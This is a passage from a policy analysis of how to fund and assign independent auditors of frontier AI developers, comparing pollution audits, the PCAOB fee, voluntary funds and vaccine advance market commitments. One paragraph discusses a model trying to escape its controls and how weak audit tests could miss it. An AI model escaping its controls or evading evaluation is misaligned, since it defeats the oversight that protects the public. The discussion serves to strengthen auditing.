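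Verra, which runs the largest registry of such projects, objected in *Beyond the Headlines* that the researchers had picked the 95 because they already knew these projects were bad. The 95 were less than 4 percent of Verra's 2,485 registered projects. Verra has an interest in defending its auditors, but it is right that a sample of known failures cannot show how often auditors fail. The study also had no comparison group of auditors chosen and paid by somebody else. The Gujarat experiment had both a random sample and a control group, so its evidence is much stronger.

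### How much of this would work for AI

Repeat measurements worked in Gujarat because a technician could return to a chimney a few days later and cheaply measure the same pollutant again. Some AI claims are almost as easy to check. If an auditor reports that a model completed 12 of 100 hacking tasks, a second team can rerun them with the same model version and harness. Because a model's answers vary, the second team might get 10 or 15, but a score of 60 would need an explanation.

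Other claims are much harder to check. Suppose an auditor concludes that a model does not try to escape its controls. A second team could repeat every test and find nothing, but the tests might be too weak to reveal the behaviour. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) warns that the conclusions of a passing audit may be stronger than the tests can justify. Repeating the tests would expose an auditor who had invented the results but not one who had used poor tests. To find poor tests, a fund would need a second team to design its own, which would cost far more.

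Full repeat assessments would also take up the time of scarce auditors. Existing teams can do about ten long assessments a year, so if one in five were a repeat, only eight would be left for new work. A fund could instead have a second team rerun some of the tests and reread some of the logs from each assessment. If this took a tenth of the original time, checking all ten would take only as much time as one full assessment.

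Paying auditors for accuracy would be the hardest part to copy. Gujarat's auditors earned more when their readings agreed with repeat measurements, which made sense because the repeat measurements were reliable. In AI, the first auditor might find a hidden flaw that the second team missed, and a bonus for agreement would then punish the better auditor. A fund would do better to pay a fixed fee and withhold part of it if auditors didn't keep records that let others repeat their work.

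Gujarat's regulator could compare each reading with a legal limit, and researchers could see that too many readings fell just below it. AI has no such limits, so an auditor under the Illinois law can only check whether a developer has kept its own promises. Even if lawmakers set numerical limits, seven developers would produce too few results to reveal the kind of pattern that hundreds of plants did.

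Random assignment is easier to copy if a fund first groups auditors by expertise. Even a draw between two teams that understand biological weapons prevents the developer from punishing a harsh report by hiring the other team next time. New auditors would, however, spend a good part of a six-week visit learning how the company works. As a compromise, a fund could borrow Italy's three-year term, assigning a team to a developer for three years and then replacing it. The team could then use what it had learned but would have no reappointment to lose.

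Brundage and colleagues would prefer to change how auditors are paid before the field grows much larger, and also want public registers of auditors' conflicts of interest. Experience in Gujarat and Italy supports acting early, because organisations that benefit from the old rules can delay reform or partly reverse it. Few frontier AI auditors yet have an established business to protect, although Accenture may soon have one.

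A court order also required Gujarat's plants to have audits, and the regulator could act on what the auditors found. To assign AI auditors at random, a fund would need either a law requiring developers to admit them or a binding agreement from developers to accept its choices in advance.

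## Two proposals for a fund that chooses and pays the auditors

Two proposals would stop developers from choosing and paying their own auditors. Under one, developers would contribute voluntarily to a shared fund, and under the other, the law would require them to contribute. In both, the fund would pick the auditors. The Gujarat experiment suggests that this arrangement can make auditors more honest if somebody also checks their work, but the researchers there raised the money themselves. A fund for AI audits would have to collect money from some of the world's richest companies, spend it well, and persuade or force those companies to give its auditors access.

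### A voluntary fund based on AI spending

Writing in Tech Policy Press in July 2025, Santeri Koivula and Alejandro Tlaie proposed an AI Assessment Fund inspired by German boiler inspections. After a boiler explosion at a brewery killed one person in 1865, more than 20 entrepreneurs founded an association to inspect and insure steam boilers. It grew into the first of the TÜV organisations, which now check cars and medical devices. The boiler owners probably had a stronger reason to join than AI developers have, because an explosion would wreck their own buildings, whereas most of the harm from an AI accident might fall on other people.

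Each developer would contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending (chips, data centres and other lasting assets) on general-purpose AI. An independent nonprofit would choose and pay the auditors, and would move them to a different company after a set period. Donors could add to the fund. Auditors would need good internal security and a record of red-teaming (attacking a system to find its weaknesses). They would also have a protected way to report interference, and companies that retaliated would face sanctions. But a voluntary fund has few sanctions, since expelling a company would only save it the cost of contributing.

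Koivula and Tlaie give a range of $19 billion to $100 billion for the capital spending of the top companies. At 0.05 percent of that spending, a company would pay $9.5 million to $50 million, which they round to $10 million to $50 million. They compare this to the average audit fee of a company in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies. At Section 3's estimate of $3 million per long assessment, one company's contribution would pay for three to sixteen assessments.

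Spending has risen a great deal since then. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to a Financial Times count that Tom's Hardware reported after the companies' first-quarter results. At the proposed rate, they would contribute:

0.0005 × $725 billion = $362.5 million

This is an upper bound, because the four companies also build warehouses and offices, and many of their data centres serve ordinary cloud customers. If only a third of the spending counted as AI development, the fund would receive about $121 million.

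Even the smaller sum is more than auditors could use now. The 28 assessments in Section 3, one for each of four risks at seven developers, would cost $84 million at $3 million each, and today's teams can do only about ten. An administrator who tried to spend $362.5 million in a year would mostly raise auditors' pay. About 0.012 percent of the $725 billion would cover all 28 assessments, so the fund should either start with a lower rate or save most of its income until there are more auditors.

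A fixed rate also makes the fund's income depend on construction booms. The same four companies spent about $410 billion in 2025, so their contributions would have risen by 77 percent in one year, much faster than anyone could train auditors. A fall would do more damage, because if capital spending halved, the fund would have to cancel work or draw on its savings even though the models already in use would need checking as much as before.

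Capital spending is also a poor measure of who needs an audit. OpenAI and Anthropic rent much of their computing from cloud companies, so the chips they use count as the cloud companies' capital spending. The fund could therefore collect a large sum from the owner of a data centre and very little from the developer that trains its models there. It would be fairer to count everything a developer spends on computing, rented or owned.

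### The small fund that served as a model

Koivula and Tlaie suggested that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, could start the Assessment Fund by expanding its existing AI Safety Fund. The Forum's four founders, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, announced the Safety Fund in October 2023 with more than $10 million from themselves and four donors, and expected other partners to contribute, according to OpenAI's *Frontier Model Forum updates* (2023). In December 2025, the Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* still gave the total as "over $10 million" and listed the same eight supporters. That amount would pay for about three long assessments. Under the proposed formula, a company with $19 billion of capital spending would contribute almost as much every year.

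The Safety Fund also pays for research rather than audits. Frontier Model Forum's *AI Safety Fund initiates first round of research grants* says the fund supports only projects on deployed versions of models, so it could not have paid anyone to examine a model that a developer used only internally. A later call for proposals from the AI Safety Fund offered grants of $350,000 to $600,000. The December 2025 announcement lists 11 recipients, chosen from more than 100 proposals, which received over $5 million in total. They include Apollo Research, SecureBio and Faculty, which have all since agreed to assess OpenAI or Anthropic. Small research grants may therefore help to prepare auditors, and the number of applicants suggests that many more groups would take such money.

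The Meridian Institute, an outside nonprofit, first ran the fund with advice from a committee of independent experts, grant specialists and representatives of AI companies, according to Mobile World Live's *Heavyweights eye bolstered AI security with safety fund*. In June 2025 Meridian announced that it was closing, and the Forum, an association of developers, took over. The Forum now decides how to spend the remaining money, which it has reserved for narrow research projects. There is no sign that it has favoured anyone, but a fund that paid for audits could not work this way, because developers would in effect be choosing their auditors again. Such a fund's rules would also need to name a second independent administrator in case the first one closed.

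### A compulsory fund with five accounts

Kalkar and colleagues proposed a compulsory fund in 2026. They argue that companies should pay because developers profit from their products and know the most about the risks, but may spend too little on understanding or reducing them. They belong to a foundation that promotes independent evaluation, and some also work for companies in the field, so they may benefit if the idea succeeds.

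A single public or nonprofit body would license the IVOs, the private organisations that do the assessments, and inspect their work. Within this body, a fund administrator would collect the fees, assign an IVO to each assessment and pay that IVO. The administrator would have its own governors, and neither developers nor IVOs would help govern it. A publicly accountable body would approve the administrator's budget and fees, and an outside accountant would audit the fund every year.

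The fund would divide its money between five accounts. Kalkar and colleagues do not suggest amounts, so the ones below are illustrative. They are based on ten long assessments a year, the most that existing teams can do.

| Account | What it pays for | Illustrative amount | Reason for the amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| Core verification | Contracts with IVOs | $30 million | Ten assessments at $3 million each |
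| Protected reserve | Repeat tests, retests after repairs, responses to incidents | $6 million | Partial repeats of all ten, and one full assessment after an incident |
| Shared methods and new entrants | Training, reusable tests, checks of evaluators' skills | $5 million | One new team's fixed costs for a year |
| Public reporting | Combined findings from many assessments | $1 million | Assumption |
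| Administration and oversight | Assigning work, security, appeals, financial audits | $3 million | Assumption |

The total is $45 million, or about $6.4 million for each of seven developers. Because neither the developers nor the original auditors could block spending from the protected reserve, repeat tests would be harder to drop than they were in Gujarat.

The account for new entrants is the one most likely to increase the supply of audits. A trained team of six could do two assessments a year, so spending $5 million a year to add one new team annually would raise capacity from ten assessments a year to twelve, then fourteen, reaching 28 after nine years. To get there in three years, the administrator would have to spend about $15 million a year on new entrants and find 18 suitable people each year. It would also have to pay for the extra assessments, at about $6 million a year for each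 new team.

Kalkar and colleagues would base each developer's fee on how much work it was likely to create for auditors, with bands set by the number of model families, important changes to them, the access auditors need and the difficulty of the assessment. These fees would match the need for audits more closely than fees based on capital spending, but they would give developers a reason to play down their changes. If the fee were $3 million for a model family and $500,000 for each important change, a developer with one family that made six such changes in a year would owe $6 million. By describing four of them as minor, it would save $2 million and avoid four checks. The administrator would need its own definition of an important change, and probably a way to inspect the developer's records.

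IVOs would compete for each job by submitting a plan that described the question, the system version, the methods and the evidence they needed. A committee would first reject any plan with inadequate methods, security, expertise or staffing, then compare the prices of the rest. If three IVOs bid $2 million, $2.8 million and $3.6 million, and the cheapest could not protect the developer's files, the committee would choose between the other two. It would also consider how inspectors had rated each bidder's earlier work, and could rotate jobs among qualified IVOs. These rules should discourage bidders from lowering quality to win on price.

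It would not hold down prices without competition. If only one team could assess a model's ability to help with biological weapons, it could ask for $5 million, and the committee would have to pay, wait or hire someone less capable. The fund could then ask to see the team's costs and limit its profit. It could also use the account for new entrants to train a second team, which would take longer but would solve the problem.

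An IVO would be paid in stages, for example when it had finished collecting data, handed over an organised file of evidence and submitted the final report. Payment would depend on whether certified evaluators had done the work and followed the plan, with reasons given for any changes. The administrator would not see the findings, and they would not affect payment. This would remove a reason to exaggerate faults as well as the usual reason to be lenient.

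Payment in stages could be difficult for a small auditor. In Section 3's budget, a team's fixed costs are $5 million a year. If preparation and a four-month visit took five months, the team would spend about $2.1 million on fixed costs alone before its first payment. Many nonprofits do not have that much to spare, so the fund should pay part of the fee at the start. It should also decide what happens if the developer withholds the data. Under a strict reading of the contract, the auditor could not finish collecting data and would not be paid, so the developer could punish the auditor even though the fund controls the payment. The fund could prevent this by treating a documented refusal of access as completion of that stage.

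Kalkar and colleagues also want IVOs to assess how AI works in particular settings, such as schools and hiring departments, and would eventually charge the organisations that use it. They reasonably argue that a model can be safe in one setting and harmful in another. But 1,000 such assessments at $100,000 each would cost $100 million, more than twice the illustrative budget. Some of the work would need teachers or employment experts and would not compete with audits of frontier developers, but both kinds of work would need people who know how to test models. Separate budgets would stop the many small assessments from crowding out the few large audits.

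### How American companies pay for oversight of their auditors

The main precedent for the compulsory fee is the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). Congress created this nonprofit after the Enron scandal to write standards for accounting firms and inspect their audits of public companies. It gets most of its money from a compulsory accounting support fee. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, must approve the fee and the board's budget every year.

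The PCAOB starts with the total it needs, subtracts the registration and annual fees it collects, and divides the rest, called the support fee, between public companies and stockbrokers, according to PCAOB's *Accounting Support Fee*. Its 2026 budget was $362.1 million. By coincidence, a levy of 0.05 percent on the four technology companies' capital spending would raise almost the same amount, $362.5 million. The support fee for 2026 was $306.0 million, of which public companies owed $280.3 million and stockbrokers $25.7 million, as the SEC (2026) announced in January.

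PCAOB's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains how the board divides the companies' part. Each company's share depends on its average market value over the previous year:

company's fee = total fee × (company's market value ÷ market value of all the companies that pay)

Most companies worth $75 million or less pay nothing, and so do investment funds worth $500 million or less. The board counts larger investment funds at a tenth of their value. Suppose it had to collect $10 million from two manufacturers, worth $60 billion and $30 billion, and an investment fund worth $100 billion. It would count the fund as $10 billion, so the three would pay $6 million, $3 million and $1 million.

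If all three doubled in value, they would still pay the same amounts. The PCAOB decides how much it needs and then divides the bill, whereas the AI Assessment Fund would set a rate and receive whatever that raised. The PCAOB's method is much better suited to AI audits, since the number of audits that auditors can do in a year does not rise with the price of data centres. However, spending on AI computing would be a better basis for dividing the bill than market value, because a developer with no publicly traded shares has no daily market value, and Alphabet's share price reflects its advertising business as well as its AI.

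The PCAOB also has an effective way to collect. A company has 30 days to pay its invoice, after which it owes interest at 6 percent a year. A company that owed $2.8 million, or 1 percent of the public companies' total, would pay about $168,000 in interest for being a year late. A more serious penalty is that the company's auditor generally may not sign a clean opinion on its accounts while the fee is overdue, and public companies need that opinion to satisfy their legal duties to investors. A company that disputes its bill has 60 days to file a petition, and its auditor may sign while the petition is pending. A one-time exception also lets the auditor sign so that the company can meet an urgent filing deadline.

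To get developers to pay, an AI fund would need to be able to withhold something they want as much as public companies want a clean audit opinion. Under the Illinois Act, that could be the yearly audit. If the law accepted only audits from the fund, and the fund sent an auditor only after the developer had paid, late payment would lead to a fine. But the first fine is at most $1 million, less than the illustrative fee of $6.4 million, so the fund would also need the power to sue for unpaid fees. Kalkar and colleagues include this power in their proposal.

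The support fee pays for oversight of auditors, but public companies still choose their own auditors and pay them separately. The PCAOB therefore shows that a body can collect money from competing companies by formula, year after year, but not that it can assign auditors or buy audits well. It is a closer model for the body that would license and inspect IVOs. Brundage and colleagues recommend a body of that kind for AI, and it could exist without a fund.

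The PCAOB's income is also open to political pressure. The SEC cut the support fee by 18.4 percent for 2026, while the budget fell by 9.4 percent. The SEC's chairman, Paul Atkins, said the fee "functions as a tax" and warned against excessive burdens on business. An 18.4 percent cut to a $45 million AI fund would remove $8.3 million, the cost of nearly three assessments. Federal rules on automatic spending cuts also required the PCAOB to hold back $20.6 million of its 2026 budget, according to the SEC's *Order Approving Public Company Accounting Oversight Board Budget* (2026), even though the money did not come from taxpayers. A law that created an AI fund should exempt it from such rules and let it sign multi-year contracts.

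Approval can also be slow. The PCAOB sent the SEC its first outline of the 2026 budget in March 2025 and received final approval ten months later. Kalkar and colleagues report that leading developers release a model about every two months, so a fund might face five releases it had not planned for while it waited. The protected reserve would let it respond without asking for more money.

### Three other ways to collect the money

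Since 1992, drug companies have paid fees that help fund the Food and Drug Administration's review of their clinical trials. They cannot avoid the fee by choosing a cheaper or more lenient reviewer, because only the agency can approve a drug for sale in the United States. A fee is easiest to collect when the company needs a decision from the body that charges it. American developers can release an AI model without anyone's approval, so an audit fund could not rely on that need to collect fees unless the law changed.

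Meta pays for its Oversight Board, which hears appeals against the company's decisions to remove or keep posts, through an irrevocable trust. The trust began with $130 million for six years. A company owned by the trust employs the board members and cannot end a member's contract unless separate trustees agree. Meta cannot take the money back after a ruling it dislikes, but it can decide how much to add when the trust runs low, as it did in 2026. Money paid in advance therefore protects auditors for a few years at most, and the protection weakens as the balance falls. A voluntary AI fund could reduce this problem by asking developers to renew their contributions when three years of money remain instead of one.

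Clothing brands that sign the International Accord, an agreement on the safety of textile and garment workers, jointly pay for a central office and programmes in each country, with fees on a sliding scale. It is encouraging that competing brands can agree to share such costs. But brands that do not sign do not pay, and the more that stay out, the more the others have to contribute. If seven developers shared a $45 million fund equally and two left, each of the other five would have to pay $9 million instead of $6.4 million, and some of them might leave too.

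### Free-riding and competition law

The audits could hurt a rich developer much more than the contribution of 0.05 percent, which is too small to explain why it would refuse to join a voluntary fund. According to an article in Lawfare, a company that spends more on safety releases its models later, loses customers and may lose the investors who pay for its next model. The article cites Anthropic, which dropped a safety guarantee for new models because it saw little sense in making commitments alone while competitors were "blazing ahead". A developer that stayed out of the fund would avoid the fee, the delay and the risk of a bad report.

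The most careful developers would therefore be the most likely to join, and the fund might spend its money auditing the companies that needed it least. It could test the public models of companies that did not contribute, as METR did with three Chinese models, but it would learn little about their internal systems. A levy would bring every developer within the country's jurisdiction into the fund, though it could not force a developer based entirely abroad to let auditors into its offices. To keep companies from moving abroad to avoid the levy, a government could charge any developer that sells access to its models in the country.

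Competition law is a bigger problem for a voluntary fund than for a compulsory one. It restricts agreements between rivals about prices, output and customers, and can restrict exchanges of sensitive information. Developers running a fund together might discuss when their next models would be ready so that they could schedule audits. They might also agree not to release models until the audits were finished, which a court could see as an agreement to limit output. Koivula and Tlaie want an independent nonprofit to run the fund partly for this reason. The nonprofit could collect each developer's release dates without disclosing them to the others.

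Their formula would also let a rival work out a developer's AI spending from its contribution. A contribution of $9.5 million, divided by 0.0005, implies spending of $19 billion. The administrator should publish only the total, or assign developers to broad bands. Disclosure rules might conflict with this, since the public has a good reason to know who pays for audits. Publishing each developer's band, but not the exact sum, would be a sensible compromise.

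Developers that bought all their audits together could also force down the price. One more audit adds $0.5 million to the costs of an auditor with an idle team, so the auditor gains from any fee above that. A fund could therefore offer $1 million per audit and probably find takers for a while. But two such audits a year would contribute only $1 million towards a team's fixed costs of $5 million, so the auditor would eventually close the team, reducing the supply of audits. A levy set by law would protect developers from most accusations of a cartel, because they would be obeying the law instead of making an agreement, but its administrator could also set fees too low. The rules should require the administrator to pay fees that cover the full cost of an efficient team.

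### Who would control the money and the tests

A fund makes the auditors less dependent on any one developer, but the fund may depend on a few large ones. If one company accounted for $200 billion of the $725 billion in capital spending, it would supply about 28 percent of the fund's income, nearly twice the looser 15 percent limit that other professions apply to a single client. The company could threaten to leave a voluntary fund if it disliked the auditors. It could not opt out of a levy, but it could lobby legislators to reduce the fee, and it would have more money for lobbying than the fund would.

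Public money could dilute the influence of the largest contributors. The Health Effects Institute, which studies air pollution, receives money from the American government and vehicle makers. Kalkar and colleagues note that one committee oversees its research and another reviews the results, and that both are independent of the sponsors. If the government paid a third of an AI fund's budget, a company that would otherwise supply 28 percent would supply about 19. That is still a large share, so separate, independent committees probably matter more than public money.

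Kalkar and colleagues protect the fund from industry influence better than Koivula and Tlaie do. Under their proposal, companies and IVOs could give technical advice on what work the fund should order, but could not vote on contracts. Koivula and Tlaie would have the nonprofit draw on advice from industry and civil society, and would involve industry in setting the requirements for auditors, but they do not state who would have the final say. Companies have useful knowledge about which tests are practical, but the fund should publish their advice so outsiders can see which parts it accepted.

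Developers can also gain influence by helping to design the tests. Demis Hassabis, who leads Google DeepMind, has proposed a standards body that developers would pay for. Tech Trenches' *We Pay You to Slow Us Down*, a newsletter commentary, points out that developers would help design the body's first tests, and that the body would create its own secret tests only "eventually". Its board would consist of independent experts and open-source representatives, not company executives. That would help, but the board could still approve tests that developers already knew their models would pass. A fund could avoid this by paying auditors to write the first tests, perhaps from the account for shared methods, and keeping some secret from the start.

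Even an honest administrator might struggle to choose good auditors. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very hard to make test results meaningful outside the specific settings of the test. If experts cannot easily tell whether a test predicts a model's real-world behaviour, neither can a committee reading three competing plans. Most people with the necessary knowledge work for developers or auditors, so conflict-of-interest rules would exclude many of them from the committee. Retired researchers and academics could fill some places, and government institutes could lend staff.

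The administrator would also have to pay well. In its 2026 budget decision, the SEC cut the pay of the PCAOB's chair by 52 percent and that of other board members by 42 percent. A similar cut would make it hard for an AI fund to keep people who could earn far more at a developer. Kalkar and colleagues suggest it may be wise to protect the licensing body from government salary caps, and the same reasoning applies to the fund.

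Competitive bidding also takes up auditors' time. If three teams bid for each of ten assessments and each plan took 15 working days to write, the teams would spend 450 days on bids, which is nearly a year's work for two of the existing 30 auditors. Two-thirds of that time would go into losing bids. With so few teams, the fund would do better to approve each of them once a year for particular kinds of work, assign jobs in rotation and agree on a detailed plan only with the team it had picked. It could introduce competitive bidding later, when there were enough auditors to compete for the work.

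### Whether developers would let the auditors in

Neither fund could do much if a developer refused to give auditors access. Under the White House Accord, companies pledge to work with an outside auditor, but each company can choose which one. NPR reports that evaluators face an imbalance of power because there are no uniform rules. Koivula and Tlaie write that auditors must have sufficient access, and suggest encrypted analysis and secure testing environments to protect developers' secrets. These measures would address some of the developers' objections, but they would not oblige a developer to accept a team it distrusted.

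Under the compulsory scheme, a developer could object to an auditor only by documenting a conflict of interest or a lack of qualifications. If the two sides disagreed about access, the developer could offer an alternative, and an arbitrator would make a final and binding decision. An auditor that still did not receive enough evidence could say so in its report, so a developer could no longer get a clean report by hiding the worst material. These rules would need new legislation, because the Illinois Act and the FRONTIER Act both let the developer choose the auditor.

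British financial regulation offers a precedent. According to Kalkar and colleagues, the Financial Conduct Authority can order an expert review of a firm it regulates and can appoint the reviewer itself, and the firm pays. Firms have to accept this because the regulator already has legal power over them. A government that did not want to assign every AI auditor could begin with a similar power and use it after an accident or a suspicious report. That would require fewer auditors than a full system of assignments, but developers would still choose their own auditors the rest of the time.

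A voluntary fund could ask developers to agree in advance to accept its auditors, and might have to offer them something in return, such as letting each developer reject one team a year without giving a reason. If the fund drew at random from five teams and paid $3 million per assessment, a team that a developer rejected for a harsh report would lose a one-in-five chance of the job, worth $600,000 on average. That is much less than the $3 million it would lose if it were that developer's regular auditor. All the developers might reject the same team and leave it with no work, so the fund could stop accepting rejections of a team after the second one in a year.

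Even an auditor whose appointment and income are guaranteed needs the developer's employees to talk. Mikita Balesni, one of the three safety researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October, wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that somebody would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders, according to CNBC. OpenAI disputed his account. Whoever is right, paying the auditor would not protect a developer's staff, so the fund's agreement with the developer would have to forbid retaliation against employees who answer an auditor's questions. It would also have to state which information employees may share, so that they could not later be dismissed for an honest answer.

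## Advance commitments for pneumococcal vaccine and carbon removal

In 2007, five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to help buy pneumococcal vaccine for low-income countries, before manufacturers could make enough of it. Purchases grew from 7 million doses in 2010 to 161 million in 2019. Nobody knows how much of that growth would have happened anyway, and critics think the donors paid two large drug companies too much. In 2022, a group of companies led by Stripe made a similar promise to firms that remove carbon dioxide from the air. Both promises are advance market commitments, but they need different contracts because the vaccine was nearly ready and the carbon removal methods were still experimental.

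### Why suppliers build too little

A vaccine factory is expensive to build and fairly cheap to run. Before building one, a manufacturer needs to expect a price that covers both costs. Afterwards it cannot get the construction money back, so it gains from selling at any price above the running cost. A large buyer can therefore bargain the price down, and a manufacturer who expects that will build a small factory or none. Economists call this a hold-up problem. *Advance Market Commitments* (Kremer, Levin and Snyder, 2020) argues for promising a price in advance mainly to solve it. All three helped design the pneumococcal commitment, so they are partly judging their own work.

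A simplified version of their argument needs four quantities. Let *c* be the running cost of a dose, *k* the cost of building the capacity to make it, and *v* what the dose is worth to the buyer. Let *b* be the share of the gains that the manufacturer can win in bargaining, from 0 to 1. Once the factory exists, the two sides bargain over the difference between *v* and *c*, and the price is:

*p* = *c* + *b*(*v* − *c*)

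The manufacturer recovers its construction costs only if *b*(*v* − *c*) is at least *k*, but the factory is worth building whenever *v* − *c* is at least *k*. If *b* is less than 1, manufacturers will not build some worthwhile factories.

Suppose a dose costs $2 to make, plus $3 for building the factory, and is worth $10 to the buyer. If they negotiate the price after the factory is built, they are dividing the $8 difference between the cost of making a dose and its value. A manufacturer that can win a quarter of that difference will get a price of $4. This is $1 less than the full cost, so the manufacturer will not build, even though each dose is worth twice what it costs. A manufacturer with no bargaining power would get only $2. If the buyer makes a binding promise of $5 before construction starts, the manufacturer can build without a loss and the buyer still gains $5 per dose. Auditors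 with idle teams face the same pressure, as in Section 6's example of a fund that offers $1 million per audit.

A company promised extra money for each dose may still build too little capacity. Suppose donors offered $3.50 a dose on top of the ordinary price until they had spent $1.5 billion, and only one company made the vaccine. The company would collect the whole sum after selling about 429 million doses. This would take nearly nine years with capacity for 50 million doses a year, and a little over four with capacity for 100 million. A bigger factory would bring in the same total sooner. Kremer and colleagues therefore recommend tying each company's share of the fund to the capacity it promises.

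### How the pneumococcal commitment worked

Pneumococcus is a bacterium that causes pneumonia and meningitis. When the donors made their pledge, the World Health Organization (WHO) estimated that the bacterium killed more than 700,000 children under five a year in developing countries. Rich countries already had a vaccine against the strains common there, and vaccines against the strains common in poor countries were in late trials. The donors therefore mainly needed companies to make enough vaccine rather than invent one.

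Italy pledged $635 million to the pneumococcal vaccine commitment, Britain $485 million, Canada $200 million, Russia $80 million, and Norway and the Gates Foundation $50 million each, according to Gavi, the international alliance that pays for vaccines in low-income countries. The World Bank held the money and promised to pay on schedule even if a donor defaulted, as Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* explains. A company could therefore plan a factory without worrying that a new government in a donor country would withdraw its pledge.

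Each company that took part signed a ten-year contract to supply a fixed number of doses a year at a base price of no more than $3.50. On roughly the first fifth of the doses, it received a subsidy of another $3.50, making $7.00 in all. The target was 200 million doses a year, and a company's share of the fund matched its share of the target. For a company that promised *X* million doses a year, the total subsidy was:

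$1.5 billion × *X*/200 = $7.5 million × *X*

A company that promised 30 million doses a year therefore earned a subsidy of $225 million. At $3.50 per dose, that would cover about 64 million of the 300 million doses in the ten-year contract, or 21 percent. The subsidy averaged $0.75 across all 300 million doses, so the average price was at most $4.25. Paying the subsidy early helped companies recover the cost of their factories, and the cap on the base price stopped them charging more afterwards.

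The vaccine also had to meet a written specification covering the strains it protected against and its packaging. WHO checked its quality, and an independent committee decided whether it met the specification. GSK and Pfizer signed provisional contracts in March 2010 that took effect only when the committee accepted their vaccines in April and August, according to Gavi's *1st supply agreements*.

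The commitment guaranteed vaccine companies a price, but it guaranteed the sale of only a small share of their doses. Countries had to apply for the vaccine and contribute to its cost. UNICEF, which did the buying, promised to take 20 percent of a company's yearly supply in the first year of a contract, 15 percent in the second and 10 percent in the third. For a company supplying 30 million doses a year, this came to 13.5 million doses out of 300 million over ten years.

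In 2013 Gavi gave Pfizer a stronger guarantee, promising to pay the base price on 80 percent of the doses contracted for 2013 through 2015. In return, Pfizer cut the price from $3.50 to $3.40 and then to $3.30, including on doses still due under its older contracts. The reduction was only about 6 percent, but it shows that a supplier may accept a lower price in exchange for more certain revenue.

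The $1.5 billion commitment also covered only part of the cost. By the end of 2019, Gavi had paid $4.2 billion for the vaccine, about $1.2 billion from the commitment and $3 billion from its general budget. A donor that copied the subsidy without Gavi's regular income could not have paid the base price.

### Doses, countries and prices

The table uses figures from Gavi's annual report. The base price is the lowest available that year, and coverage is the share of children in the 73 eligible countries who received all three doses.

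| Year | Doses bought | Countries using the vaccine | Coverage | Base price per dose |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 million | 1 | 1% | $3.50 |
| 2012 | 58 million | 24 | 9% | $3.50 |
| 2014 | 100 million | 46 | 28% | $3.30 |
| 2016 | 164 million | 57 | 43% | $3.30 |
| 2018 | 149 million | 59 | 48% | $2.95 |
| 2019 | 161 million | 60 | Not yet reported | $2.90 |

Purchases grew quickly until 2016 and then levelled off. India, which has by far the most children of the eligible countries, did not start using the vaccine until 2017, and then only in some states. Nigeria needed fewer doses in 2018 than planned because a survey found that it was vaccinating fewer children than officials had thought. Purchases never reached the target of 200 million doses a year in that decade.

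Kremer and colleagues would have liked lower payments from countries and faster contracts. UNICEF held some money back in each round to attract new manufacturers, and 52 percent of the fund remained after the second round. But the next manufacturer, the Serum Institute of India, came much later than the planners had assumed. It signed a contract in June 2020 for 10 million doses a year at a base price of $2.00, almost a third less than Pfizer's lowest.

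By then, the fund had committed $540 million to GSK and $697.5 million to Pfizer, together 82.5 percent of its money. The Serum Institute got $75 million. *Billion-dollar pneumonia vaccine fund closes after first non-Western firm wins tender* (Usher, 2020) reports that two days after the Serum Institute signed, the donors moved the remaining money to a new fund for Covid-19 vaccines. By subtraction, that was $187.5 million. Holding money back for new companies therefore delayed some orders and gave the cheapest supplier only 5 percent of the fund.

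### Whether the commitment sped up supply

The best evidence that the advance commitment helped comes from comparing the pneumococcal vaccine with one that Gavi bought without such a commitment. Kremer and colleagues chose the vaccine against rotavirus, which causes severe diarrhoea, because Gavi introduced it at about the same time. In Gavi's countries, coverage of the pneumococcal vaccine caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than coverage of the rotavirus vaccine, and shortages were less severe. They calculate that 67 million fewer babies would have received the pneumococcal vaccine if it had spread as slowly as the rotavirus vaccine.

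A single comparison cannot establish the cause. Countries may have wanted this vaccine more because pneumococcal disease kills so many children, and companies may have found it easier to make. Kremer and colleagues acknowledge that they do not know what would have happened without the commitment. Gavi's earlier *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation* also found much higher coverage than for two comparable vaccines at the same stage, but attributed this partly to other programmes and a strong WHO recommendation.

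The final evaluation, which Gavi has summarised, drew on interviews with 71 experts and comparisons with three other vaccines. The evaluators concluded that the commitment made companies more confident about demand and helped increase supply. They also found serious shortages in the first three or four years, and no evidence that the commitment sped up research on new vaccines. However, it encouraged companies to put several doses in one vial, which made the vaccine cheaper to supply.

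Details in the evaluators' full report, Gavi's *Mécanisme pilote de garantie de marché du vaccin conjugué contre le pneumocoque* (2021), weaken the case somewhat. GSK and Pfizer together invested about $500 million in extra capacity, but they had planned at least part of this before the commitment began. Gavi's countries made up only about 10 percent of the world market by value, so the companies had other reasons to expand.

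The evaluators were especially critical of the demand forecasts. Gavi and UNICEF repeatedly predicted more demand than there was, and predicted it too early. Companies had to pay to store vaccine that nobody had ordered, and they stopped trusting the forecasts. Since UNICEF had guaranteed only a small part of each contract, the forecasts were the companies' main reason to expect the remaining sales. A larger guaranteed order would have made companies less dependent on the forecasts, but Gavi would have had to pay for doses that countries did not want.

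The commitment probably brought some supply forward, given how consistently this vaccine outpaced the others. The evidence does not support a precise estimate of how much.

### Whether the donors overpaid

MSF Access Campaign (2020), part of the medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières, argues that the donors set the price too high because they knew too little about the companies' costs. It objects to the $7.00 price on early doses and to how little the base price fell afterwards, about 15 percent over a decade. When the Serum Institute won its contract, MSF Access Campaign also pointed out that the companies had already sold $56 billion of pneumococcal vaccine worldwide.

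The size of the subsidy supports the criticism. GSK and Pfizer's combined share was about $1.24 billion, roughly two and a half times what they invested in extra capacity, and they also earned the base price on every dose. Their profit is impossible to calculate without their production costs, but the subsidy looks generous for a vaccine that was already in late trials.

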